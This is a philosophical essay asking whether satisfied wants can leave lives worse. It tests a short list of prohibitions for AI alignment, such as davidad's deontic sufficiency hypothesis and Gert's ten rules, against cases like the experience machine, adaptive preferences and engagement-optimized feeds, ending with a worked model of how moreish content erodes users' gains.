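# When people get what they want and their lives get worse

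## Satisfied wants, worse lives, and a short list of prohibitions

In philosophy, a person's well-being is how well her life goes for her, as distinct from how moral or admirable she is. Most people assume that a life goes better when the person living it gets more of what she wants and feels content. Some thought experiments challenge that assumption, including one in Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (2020), a commentary on the British philosopher Derek Parfit. An eccentric billionaire offers a woman a Brand-New Life. She would move to a city that doesn't appeal to her, live among people she has no wish to know and take up a career that doesn't interest her, and she could never return to her home, her family or her present work. She would also get a "complacency pill" that gradually makes her want the new city, friends and career, until she stops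 missing the old ones. Her present life is a good one with some disappointments, but far more of her wants would be satisfied in the new life.

Heathwood suspects that very few people with a minimally decent life would even contemplate the offer. Yet it is hard to say what would be wrong with the result. After the pill takes effect, the woman is glad to be where she is, and she comes out ahead on any count of satisfied wants. If she has lost something, she doesn't miss it. Can a person have every want met, feel content, and still have a worse life? If so, by whose measure is it worse?

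The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. A powerful AI that gave people what they asked for could presumably lead many people into lives like this one. Some researchers hope to make such systems safe without first settling what a good life is, and these lives are a hard case for that approach.

### Why a short list might be enough

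An AI ordered to make the world good would seem to need a theory of the good life, but there isn't one that everyone accepts. Under one proposal for getting around this, an AI needs to know only a short list of near-universal prohibitions (on killing, injury, coercion, theft and deception) to serve people safely.

The most explicit version in alignment research comes from a researcher who writes as davidad. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), he asked how to build an AI that would end the "acute risk period", the years in which a badly built AI could cause a catastrophe, without causing a catastrophe itself. He thought it was too hard to start by aiming the system at coherent extrapolated volition, an older alignment idea that means, roughly, whatever humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He proposed first finding a much weaker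 property that would guarantee that some of the worst things stay within limits, and leaving the rest of ethics for later. He compared this to protecting one's hearing. Someone who keeps the sound level below 80 decibels can be confident that her ears are safe, even if she understands nothing about music.

He called the underlying bet the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that there are some danger signs people can understand, that an AI keeping all of them at zero will very probably not destroy humanity, and that keeping them at zero is possible with technology within reach.

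The formal statement starts from a world-model, a predictive model of how the world works that scientists can read and check. A trajectory $\tau$ is one possible course of events in that model over a finite stretch of time. Each danger sign is a feature, a function that gives every trajectory a number no higher than zero:

$$f_i(\tau) \in (-\infty, 0], \quad i = 1, \dots, n$$

The hypothesis then makes two claims about some set of features that humans can understand:

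1. If every $f_i(\tau)$ is near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable, meaning that humanity avoids extinction or a comparable disaster.
2. Holding every $f_i$ at 0 is feasible, with high probability, using scientifically accessible technologies.

Suppose that $f_1$ tracks killing. A trajectory in which nobody kills anybody gets 0, and each killing lowers the number. Because the interval stops at 0, an AI earns no credit for the good it does. Every feature also has to stay near 0, so good conduct under one heading can't make up for a breach under another. A safety engineer would want both properties, but they also mean that a world of thriving people and a world of people in a pleasant stupor can get the same score.

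The favourite candidate for what the features should measure is "boundaries", an idea that davidad took from Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. A person has an inside and an outside, and many of the acts that everyone condemns involve someone crossing the line between the two without permission. The hope is to define that line mathematically as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, so that once you know the state of the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside. An AI that guards such lines could stop violence and pandemics. It probably could not use the same mandate to stop people dying of cancer, because a cancer grows inside the blanket and the AI would have to cross the line to reach it. On this picture, whatever goes on inside a contented mind is in the same protected zone.

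Besides the prohibitions, davidad wanted a "baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for at least a person's previous standard of living. He meant the proposal as a stopgap, but suggested it might last "some number of decades", which is long enough for people to spend much of their lives under a system that checks for nothing beyond the prohibitions and this minimum.

His views have since changed. A 2024 note on the same post calls the draft largely outdated. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, a later conversation with Gabriel Alfour, davidad defends a belief he dates to 2025–2026, that the most advanced language models have grasped what it means to be good and that this makes alignment far easier than he had thought. Alfour replies that no person or machine has yet discovered what it means to be good. When they turn to abortion, they disagree almost at once about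 the moral weight of the first weeks of pregnancy. A short list of prohibitions remains appealing partly because it lets an AI's designers avoid such disagreements.

It is in dispute whether rules of this kind deliver safety at all. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that systems which follow standard versions of rule-based ethics need not be especially safe. He adds that an AI could behave quite safely and still be morally unacceptable, such as an abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers who know not to take its insults seriously. Cases where people get what they want and their lives get worse raise a milder version of this second worry.

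### Ten rules as a worked example

The American philosopher Bernard Gert spent much of his career on a short list of prohibitions. *How common morality relates to business and the professions* starts from five harms that, he claims, all rational people avoid unless they have an adequate reason not to: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Five rules forbid causing these harms directly, and five more forbid conduct that tends to cause them.

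1. Do not kill (or cause permanent loss of consciousness).
2. Do not cause pain (mental pain such as anxiety included).
3. Do not disable (by causing the loss of physical, mental or volitional abilities).
4. Do not deprive of freedom (including freedom from being acted upon, and resources and opportunity to act).
5. Do not deprive of pleasure (or of sources of pleasure).
6. Do not deceive (which covers more than lying).
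7. Keep your promises.
8. Do not cheat.
9. Obey the law.
10. Do your duty (in the everyday sense, chiefly the duties of one's job).

Gert was writing about people, but one feature of the rules would suit a machine that deals with millions of strangers. A person can obey all ten at every moment and toward everybody. That isn't possible with what Gert calls moral ideals, such as "Relieve pain", because nobody can relieve everyone's pain. So he thinks a society may punish people for breaking the rules but can only encourage them to follow the ideals.

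Gert would have been wary of programming the list into a computer, though, because he thought it dangerous to offer a moral system that someone could apply mechanically. Each rule has justified exceptions, which a person finds by asking what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed. People who agree on the five harms still rank them differently. In disputes over speed limits, for example, they weigh a small loss of freedom for millions against a few more deaths. Gert also called it "a serious mistake" to think that morality consists only of prohibitions and requirements. Stratton-Lake (2005), reviewing Gert's *Common Morality*, goes further and argues that someone who refuses to give help she could easily provide seems to fail at something morality demands, while Gert's scheme treats her refusal only as a missed ideal.

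### Three accounts of a life that goes well

The rules cover what people may do to one another, not whether the people affected have good lives. The usual classification of theories of a good life still comes from Parfit's *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984), which divides them into theories based on pleasure, on desires and on a list of goods. Overviews such as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) use this division, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

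Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. It is attractive because it seems that nothing could benefit a person except in so far as she enjoys it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure's value by its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes a soul waiting to enter the world, who may choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, which feels some faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by saying that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, but critics have long answered that a view which ranks pleasures by their nobility is no longer hedonism.

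Theories of preference satisfaction hold that a life goes better as more of the person's preferences come true. A preference counts as satisfied when the world is as she prefers it to be, whatever she feels about it. Someone who strongly wants not to be deceived, and who wrongly believes that nobody is deceiving her, is therefore worse off even though she feels fine. Many economists adopted views of this kind. The chapter *Desire-fulfillment theory* in the *Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Well-Being* quotes the economist John Harsanyi, for whom the "ultimate criterion" of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Without some limit, the theory counts desires that seem to have no bearing on the person's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and wanting him cured. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it, and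 it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better as a result. He therefore prefers versions that count only desires about one's own life. Other versions replace a person's current wants with her considered preferences, which are what she would want after reflection, with full information and without momentary impulse.

On the objective-list view, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being betrayed, manipulated or deprived of dignity. Much of this list overlaps with what people want, so preference theorists and defenders of the list disagree mostly about whether something like deception is bad for people because they don't want it, as preference theorists think, or whether people don't want it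 because it is bad for them. They reach different conclusions about someone like the man John Rawls imagined, who could do important work in mathematics and, knowing this, prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass.

Parfit saw that the deepest difference between these accounts is whether they rely on facts about value. Preference accounts are purely descriptive and need only facts about what a person wants, or would want if she knew more. Ordinary hedonism can likewise rely only on how she feels. These are inside standards, which judge how well a life goes by what the person feels, wants or would want on reflection. The objective-list view supplies an outside standard, by which a life can be poor even if the person is content and would stay so on reflection. An AI could in principle learn about feelings and wants by observing people and asking them. But somebody has to decide what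 goes on the list of goods, and the short list of prohibitions was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### Five cases

Philosophers test these theories on invented lives that would seldom occur. Five such cases, labeled with the same letters from here on, also challenge the short list of prohibitions.

Case A is the experience machine. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, imagined a device that gives a person any experiences she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return, though none of them are real. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, a person who enters stays for the rest of her life and forgets that she entered. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply machines to anyone who wants one. In Case A, she chooses to enter.

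Case B, the drug. With full knowledge of what it does, a person agrees to take an addictive drug that gives her an extremely strong desire for another injection every morning. The injection brings neither pleasure nor pain, she always has one to hand, and the rest of her day goes on as before. (The drug is Parfit's, but his addict never wanted it and always regrets it; the consent is a change.)

Case C is a deprived person, a woman who grew up in a poor and remote place with little schooling, little money and few people to talk to. Her wants have shrunk to fit her options. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. When a helper asks what she would like, she truthfully answers that she has enough.

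In Case D, the feed, a company practises engagement optimization, which means choosing what to show people by predicting what will keep them clicking, watching or replying. Every evening a man opens its app, meaning to stay for ten minutes, and stays for three hours. He wants to see each thing at the moment he watches it.

Case E is permanent contentment. A healthy, well-informed adult accepts a treatment that will keep her content for life, whatever happens. Her work and friendships lapse, but she doesn't mind and never regrets the choice. This is wireheading, which means producing contentment directly, by stimulating the brain or altering wants, without changing anything else in the person's life.

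The details of each case are meant to rule out a hidden crime. The woman in the machine comes to believe false things, but nobody lied to her, and she ordered the illusion knowing what it was. The drug would cause great pain if the supply failed, but it never fails. Nobody robbed or confined the woman in case C. (If she had a violent landlord, the case would be one of ordinary coercion, which any short list would prohibit.) The company behind the feed publishes nothing false and lets its users leave whenever they like. The doctor in case E conceals nothing and goes ahead only with consent. Nobody dies or loses any property. Even davidad's resource floor holds, including for the woman in case C, whose standard of living was already low.

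So features that track killing, injury, coercion, theft and deception, in their ordinary senses, would be zero in all five cases. Some of Gert's explanations of his rules might cover more. Lifelong contentment, for example, could count as losing a "volitional" ability, but it is debatable whether a reader who stretches the rule that far is still applying a prohibition or has started judging what the woman ought to want.

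Many people feel that something is wrong with at least some of these lives, but the five people living them have no complaint. Forcing the woman out of her machine would be paternalism, interference with a person against her will for her own good, and it would also break the ban on coercion. A critic could leave her there and claim only that her life has become poorer, but even that claim needs a standard. Her own wants might supply it, if something distorted them or if she would have wanted something else after better reflection. Otherwise the standard has to come from someone else, and it is not obvious who is entitled to set it.

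## The view that nothing is lost if people are satisfied

Perhaps the people in these cases have lost nothing, because they are satisfied. The critic would then need no standard, since there would be nothing to condemn. Hedonists, preference theorists and some liberal economists can all hold this view or one close to it, but for different reasons, and they disagree about the drug (case B), permanent contentment (case E) and, less predictably, the deprived woman (case C).

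### Pleasure as the only good

In *The Rationale of Reward*, Bentham wrote that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry, and more valuable if it gives more pleasure. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp gives this kind of view a careful modern defence in his 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, which argues for a strict form of hedonism, on which pleasure is good only because it is pleasant.

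Crisp imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is kind and brave, runs her own life and enjoys all of it. A second woman has been in an experience machine since birth, and it gives her exactly the same experiences as the novelist. If only pleasure counts, the two lives go equally well. Crisp expects most people to recoil from that conclusion. He asks where the reaction comes from, without asking them to ignore it.

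Part of Crisp's answer is that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it. They do better if they care about achievement and understanding, which are enjoyable to pursue and usually have enjoyable results. Someone who has always lived by that rule will presumably still be inclined to follow it in the occasional case where doing so is a mistake. Crisp also suggests how people came to value achievement. Hunter-gatherers who achieved more would have won food and esteem, and children still form their values in the light of other people's attitudes. He concedes that evolution also explains why people like pleasure, but he thinks this casts less doubt on the value of pleasure, because all human beings have sought it, while some cultures care little for individual accomplishment. That seems a weak reason, since wide agreement that pleasure is good doesn't show that nothing else is, and people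 everywhere have presumably wanted friends too.

Crisp's best argument uses a third woman, who does everything the novelist does, perhaps from duty, and enjoys none of it. He doubts that this life has any value for her. Many people will agree, but an opponent can accept that achievement benefits a person only if she enjoys it, and still think that enjoyed achievement is worth more than equally enjoyed idleness. Crisp replies that if achievement adds something alongside enjoyment, it ought to add something on its own. But his own theory also relies on features that matter only in combination. To explain why wanting an experience makes it good for a person while wanting a friendship doesn't, he says that a good thing must be both an experience and liked. If those two features can matter only together, so can achievement and enjoyment. The draft does support its modest conclusion that hedonism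 is "not clearly implausible".

In a blog post, *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp goes further and calls the experience machine a distraction. He describes a shared machine where many people live in one virtual world, make friends, and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning and skill as the real one. If these people have friendship and achievement, then those goods are what Nozick's machine lacks, and contact with the real world may not matter in itself. This doesn't help the woman in case A, whose friends aren't real people. But it means a critic of her life has to name the good she lacks, not just object that her world is fake.

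Crisp also invented the story of the soul and the oyster, and in his original the human life is the composer Joseph Haydn's. He thinks a hedonist can prefer Haydn's life, because a person may enjoy some things so much that no amount of mild pleasure makes up for losing them. A reader might say, for example, that no amount of cold lemonade could replace *Pride and Prejudice*. But suppose the angel in charge offers to change the soul's desires so that it wants the oyster's pleasures far more than Haydn's. Crisp says the hedonist "must bite the bullet" here and accept that the oyster's life would then be better. He suggests that people resist this partly because they judge the offer by their current strong preference for Haydn's life.

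A hedonist who accepts this can't treat discontented people's wants as settling what is good for them. If the treatment in case E would make a woman's life more pleasant, her life is worse without it, whatever she wants, and she is mistaken about her own good when she refuses it. Crisp's theory doesn't justify forcing the treatment on her, because it concerns only what is good for a person and leaves room for independent moral rules.

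### Wants that have adjusted

A preference theorist would let the woman refuse. The difficulty for the theorist is whether the wants of people who have adjusted to bad conditions should count like any others. The philosophers Jon Elster and Martha Nussbaum think, for different reasons, that these wants often shouldn't. The American philosopher Harriet Baber thinks such critics have misdescribed the people they write about.

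Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information. Unlike a craving, it can exist without the person feeling anything or even knowing about it. Baber, who diets, has trained herself out of longing for bread and cheese, but she still prefers them, because she would eat them if they didn't make her gain weight. Losing the longing has spared her some frustration, but she would be better off if she could eat a low-calorie Stilton.

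Baber reads Nussbaum's examples in the same way. Jayamma, an Indian woman who hauls bricks at a kiln for very low pay, doesn't spend energy resenting it. According to Baber, Jayamma would most like a better job, but since she can't get one, she prefers doing her present job without resentment to doing it with resentment. Vasanti stayed with a violent husband because she believed she would otherwise be homeless, and she left when she found that her family would take her in. Baber says neither woman had come to like what she put up with.

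So Baber would not conclude that the woman in case C has lost nothing. The woman truthfully says that she has enough, but she might well choose schooling and company if she knew they were on offer, and then she is badly off by her own preferences. Baber cites surveys on whether a husband may beat his wife as evidence that information makes a difference. The share of women in Nigeria who said it was all right fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. In Benin it fell from 39 to 10 percent over a similar period. She suspects that many of the earlier respondents were only reporting the local rules, and that they later learned of others. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a real change in women's values.

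Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, a hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with her captors, and later said that your values change in such a situation. In Baber's account, a new preference is no worse because of where it came from. She writes that rationality and autonomy matter only as means to satisfying preferences. She suggests that people may do better to deceive themselves about what they can't have than to retrain their desires deliberately, since self-deception takes less work.

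Donald Bruckner, another American philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion with a test. An adapted preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, however she came by it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, explains why this is attractive with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune. Amy is now free of them and loves the game. If somebody took it away because of the way she acquired the taste, she would suffer a second wrong on account of the first. Bruckner extends his tolerance some way towards hidden influence. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that the philosopher Ben Colburn has failed to show anything wrong with preferences that people form under influences of that kind. (To rebut one argument is not to show that such preferences are fine.)

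Breakey, an Australian philosopher, draws a more positive case from the Stoics and Epicureans of ancient Greece and Rome. Both schools saw that happiness depends heavily on whether your wants come true, so they thought it unwise to want what you can't get. Such wants bring disappointment when they fail and fear while the outcome is uncertain. They are often uncomfortable in themselves, and they crowd out other wants. They also give other people power over you, since whoever can grant or refuse what you want is in a sense your master. Almost everybody accepts this in some cases. A child who wishes she could fly gives up the wish and is better off without it.

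Breakey doesn't count resignation or self-deception as this kind of wisdom. He thinks a person who still wants something but has come to believe that her wishes don't matter has resigned herself rather than adapted, and he puts Vasanti in this group. The fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, has formed a false belief to make himself comfortable. Breakey calls this irrational, so he objects to the self-deception that Baber is willing to recommend. Baber would give the woman in case C money and good public services without trying to change her attitudes, while Breakey would also challenge any belief that her wishes don't matter. If she really has adapted, he would respect her choices about her own life, but he wouldn't treat her low expectations as a reason to offer little to anybody else.

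His argument also fits case C better than case E. The woman in case C is denied things by her circumstances, but the treatment in case E removes the woman's wants even though she had been denied nothing in particular. The Stoics would not have considered her a pupil, since they found satisfaction in acting and striving well, and she has stopped striving.

### Nobody placed to overrule

The economist Robert Sugden avoids saying what a good life is. Standard welfare economics measures how well off people are by the preferences their choices reveal, and it assumes those preferences are consistent. Behavioural economists have found that they often aren't. Many respond by asking what a person would choose if she were fully informed, attentive and self-controlled, and they treat the answer as what she really prefers. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects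 that this assumes people have an "inner rational agent", for which there is no known psychological basis.

One of Sugden's examples is an experiment by the economist Douglas Bernheim and two colleagues, who asked people to value the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its rate of return. If a person gave two different values and misunderstood compound interest, the researchers treated the value she gave for the payout description as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages for the same cash flow, and neither is more correct than the other. He is less firm about plain mistakes, and allows that it may be unobjectionable to correct a woman who picks a box because she misremembers which fruit is in it.

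In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Sugden proposed judging economic arrangements by whether each person, whenever she faces a choice, has the opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences she then wants to act on. This criterion does not require preferences to be coherent. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* compares the consumer to a sovereign, who expresses her will and has it obeyed rather than submitting her wishes to an observer for weighing. Sugden thinks markets are valuable because they supply what people will pay for "whether their reasons for wanting it are good, bad or non-existent". He also asks people to regard their future preferences as their own, even those they would not choose now. In case D, the man planned to watch for ten minutes and was still watching three hours later. On this view, he is the same man throughout, and the company served him at both moments.

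Sugden concedes that his criterion may need amending for people who would like others to enforce limits on them, for instance against passing impulses to consume harmful and addictive products. He regards such cases as exceptional, but they may not stay exceptional under engagement optimization.

He also doesn't claim that satisfied people have lost nothing. He compares himself to a financial adviser who tells a thirty-year-old client that a bigger pension is better than a smaller one. The adviser doesn't need to know whether the client will spend it on a cruise or on a home for stray dogs, and it isn't her job to say which use is better.

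### Wanting without liking

People mostly want what they enjoy, but brain research gives reason to doubt that wanting and enjoying always go together. Hedonists and preference theorists may therefore be measuring different things.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them turn on the current by pressing a lever. With electrodes in certain places, especially the septal area, some rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and they soon stopped when the experimenters cut the current. The experiment showed that the rats would work for the stimulation, but it could not show whether they enjoyed it. Many people nevertheless concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centres.

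Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, used rats' facial expressions as a separate sign of enjoyment. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes that made rats eat greedily. If the current made food more pleasant, the rats should have licked their lips more at sweet tastes. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, would not seek food but reacted normally to sugar on the tongue. Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking". He and his colleague Terry Robinson have used the distinction to explain why addicts can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. A rat's face is indirect evidence of what it feels, but the separation between pursuit and these signs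 of enjoyment is hard to dismiss.

The drug in case B makes the woman want it without making her like it. If satisfying a strong desire always makes a life better, the daily injections have made her life much better. A hedonist would say they have made it neither better nor worse. Baber does not have to give the craving extra weight because it is strong, since she relies on rankings of whole alternatives and distrusts intuitions about the strength of desires. She would ask whether the woman, knowing everything relevant, would choose the life with the drug over the life without it. The woman did choose it, so Baber has little to object to.

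The distinction between wanting and liking also raises a problem within hedonism. Crisp's 2003 draft defines a pleasure as an experience that a person desires, while she is having it, because of how it feels, and it treats stronger desire as greater enjoyment. If the brain can increase wanting without increasing liking, this account could count an experience as more enjoyable when it is only more wanted. The published version, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), defends a different account, on which enjoyment has its own feeling tone. A hedonist who accepts Berridge's results has good reason to prefer the later account.

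The verdict on case E depends on what the treatment does to the woman's brain. If it gives her a steady pleasant feeling, a hedonist will welcome it. If it only removes her complaints, he need not. Crisp points out that the mere absence of bad feeling can't be a positive good, since even a stone has it. Epicurus would have disagreed, because he thought that a mind with no unmet wants enjoys tranquility, which is itself a pleasure. Baber would ask whether the woman would still choose her old friends if she could be equally content with or without them. If so, the treatment has only removed her longing for them, as dieting removed the longing for cheese, and she is worse off than she could be. If the treatment has changed her preferences too, Baber would have no objection. Sugden would point out that she chose the treatment and can still call her friends.

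### A whole world of contented people

Suppose a whole population is content for life, does no work, and holds false beliefs about its friends and achievements. A hedonist who judges a world by how well its people's lives go must call this one a success, and a greater success than the present world if its people feel better than we do. A preference theorist can object if the people strongly want the truth, but not if they have stopped caring about it. Many readers think this is reason enough to reject both theories.

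Crisp could answer that his hedonism covers only what is good for individuals. He allows that there may also be aesthetic values, so he could say that a world without new symphonies is worse even though nobody in it is worse off. That may be enough for someone who misses the symphonies, but it won't satisfy a critic who thinks the people themselves are missing something.

A bolder reply is that the reaction is squeamishness, a response to the tanks, electrodes and altered brains people imagine and to the practical dangers these suggest. Telling people to assume that nothing will go wrong may not help, because, as Rawlette (2010) points out in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, intuitions don't always change to fit what we are told to assume. One has to fill in the concrete details that would make the worries irrelevant, and then the negative feeling may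 weaken. A critic can accept this fair point about method and still find the reaction as strong as before with all the details filled in.

Another explanation is bias toward the familiar. Crisp's remark about judging the oyster with Haydn's tastes is one version of this explanation, and some survey experiments suggest that people are reluctant to enter the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. But we could suspect the same bias in a person who has spent years in permanent contentment, since she would judge her old life with the tastes that the treatment gave her.

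Concern for third parties explains much of the unease about case E. When the woman's friendships lapse, her friends lose her, and anyone who imagines the case may feel the loss on their behalf. But in the contented world nobody misses anybody, so this explanation gets weaker as the treatment spreads. Some of the remaining unease may be about who keeps everyone fed. If machines can do that reliably, the only concern left is for the contented people themselves, and a hedonist has to say it is mistaken.

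Sugden declines to say what ultimately matters, so he doesn't have to call the contented world a success. He can defend the freedom of each person who chose it, much as the short list of prohibitions protects that freedom. But because he hasn't said what ultimately matters, he also can't assure anyone that the people in that world have lost nothing.

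## The view that people's own considered wants condemn these outcomes

Many people who dislike the feed in case D would deny that they are imposing their own standard on the man who watches it. He meant to stay for ten minutes, and afterwards he may well wish that he had. If he would reject the evening himself once he thought clearly about it, they are judging it by an inside standard, his considered preference. An AI that served considered preferences would have to learn more about people than what they click on, but it wouldn't need a list of what is good for them.

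### Wanting to want something else

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied much of the vocabulary for this view in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, so a smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, but be determined never to act on it. He has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no second-order volition for that craving to move him to act.

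Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving, but takes the drug because the craving is too strong. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to get it back if it faded. The wanton addict "does not care about his will", as quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, so he doesn't mind which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt held that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a bit stipulative, since an adult who had none would still seem to be a person.

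Frankfurt was writing about free will, not well-being, but his distinction between willing and unwilling addicts helps with case B. Parfit's original addict, who always regrets the drug, is an unwilling addict, and what has happened to him goes against his own volitions. The woman in case B agreed to the drug with full knowledge. If she is also glad of her craving, she is a willing addict, and her own wants give no grounds for complaint on her behalf.

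The man in case D is harder to classify. If he wishes that the urge to see the next video didn't move him, he resembles the unwilling addict. But he may never have thought about it, in which case he is a wanton about his evenings and has no second-order volitions for a critic to appeal to.

### What a better-informed self would want

Informed-desire theorists deal with this gap by asking what a person would want if she did think about it and knew the facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, at the right moments, and sees which of her desires remain. Nobody may praise, scold or reward her, because Brandt wanted any change in her desires to come from the facts alone. He thought an exaggerated want left over from childhood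 deprivation, for example, might fade under this treatment.

James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) counts the desires a person would have if she appreciated what their objects are really like. Like Baber, Griffin goes by the order of her preferences, not by how strongly she feels them. His example of Sigmund Freud bears on case E. Near the end of his life Freud was in great pain but refused any drug stronger than aspirin, because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. He knew what both options were like. For someone with Freud's considered preferences, permanent contentment that took away his work would be a loss by his own standards.

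Peter Railton added a refinement in *Moral Realism* (1986). A traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his own body and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton's test uses the informed self's advice because what an informed person wants for himself may not suit someone who lacks his knowledge. For example, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to have a guidebook even though he doesn't need one himself.

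On Railton's account, the woman in case C can be badly off even though she truthfully says she has enough. An adviser with her temperament who also knew what schooling and company are like would probably want them for her. This goes further than Baber's view, because Baber looks at the choices the woman is already disposed to make, while Railton's adviser might recommend things she isn't disposed to choose.

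The best-known version in economics comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their book *Nudge* (2008) recommends arranging choices so that people tend to pick what makes them better off "as judged by themselves", while staying free to pick something else. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines how much depends on that phrase. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is openly overriding a real want, since the child is right that chocolate is nice. Thaler and Sunstein aim to be more respectful. They treat many poor choices as errors and ask what the person would have chosen without those errors, a method that Sugden objects to and that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification.

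### A host, a bowl of chips and two selves

The feed fits this view best, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives it a mathematical form. The paper begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without quite meaning to. His host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes only by what the guest eats will refill it in both cases, and in the second he will make things worse while trying to be kind.

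Like the host, the platform in the model has good intentions. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that its only goal is to make its users happy, in order to show what goes wrong even without a profit motive. The platform has data on how long people stay, but not on whether they are glad they stayed.

Each user has two selves. The authors call them system 1 and system 2, and here they are the impulsive self and the reflective self. The user meets a stream of items, such as short videos. Four quantities describe what happens:

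- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as he still wants to be there.
- $W$ is what he would get from spending the same time on something else.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. The authors call this the span of his interest.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, who then moves on to the next one before the reflective self has a say. The authors call this moreishness, the quality that makes people reach for one more chip.

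A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants to be there. This lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and he gains $\bar v - W$ from each. In the second phase he has had enough, but he can't leave until an item fails to catch the impulsive self. This lasts for $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs him $W$, because he gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives the reflective self's expected gain from a session, $\mathbb{E}[S]$, and its expected length, $\mathbb{E}[T]$:

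$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \max\left(\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\; 0\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The session length can be zero because the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and stays away if he expects to be worse off for using it.

If $W = 1$, $\bar v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$, the reflective self wants five items on average and gains 2 from each, or 10 in all. Suppose the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

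| Moreishness $p$ | Items watched $\mathbb{E}[T]$ | Reflective self's gain $\mathbb{E}[S]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, time on the app nearly triples and the gain almost disappears. The longest sessions come at $p = 10/11$, where the user watches 15 items and gains nothing. At $p = 0.92$ he would expect to lose 1.5, so he quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that keeps people longest leaves them with zero gain. The platform's engagement climbs steadily as moreishness rises, until the user abruptly goes "cold turkey".

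The platform can't tell from session length alone whether a user is better off. Suppose sessions in the example lengthen from five items to ten. If this happened because $q$ rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the content held the user's real interest for longer, and his gain would double to 20. But it could also happen because $p$ rose from 0 to 5/6, in which case his gain would halve to 5. A charity's browser plug-in would have the same problem if it ranked items by the user's past behaviour.

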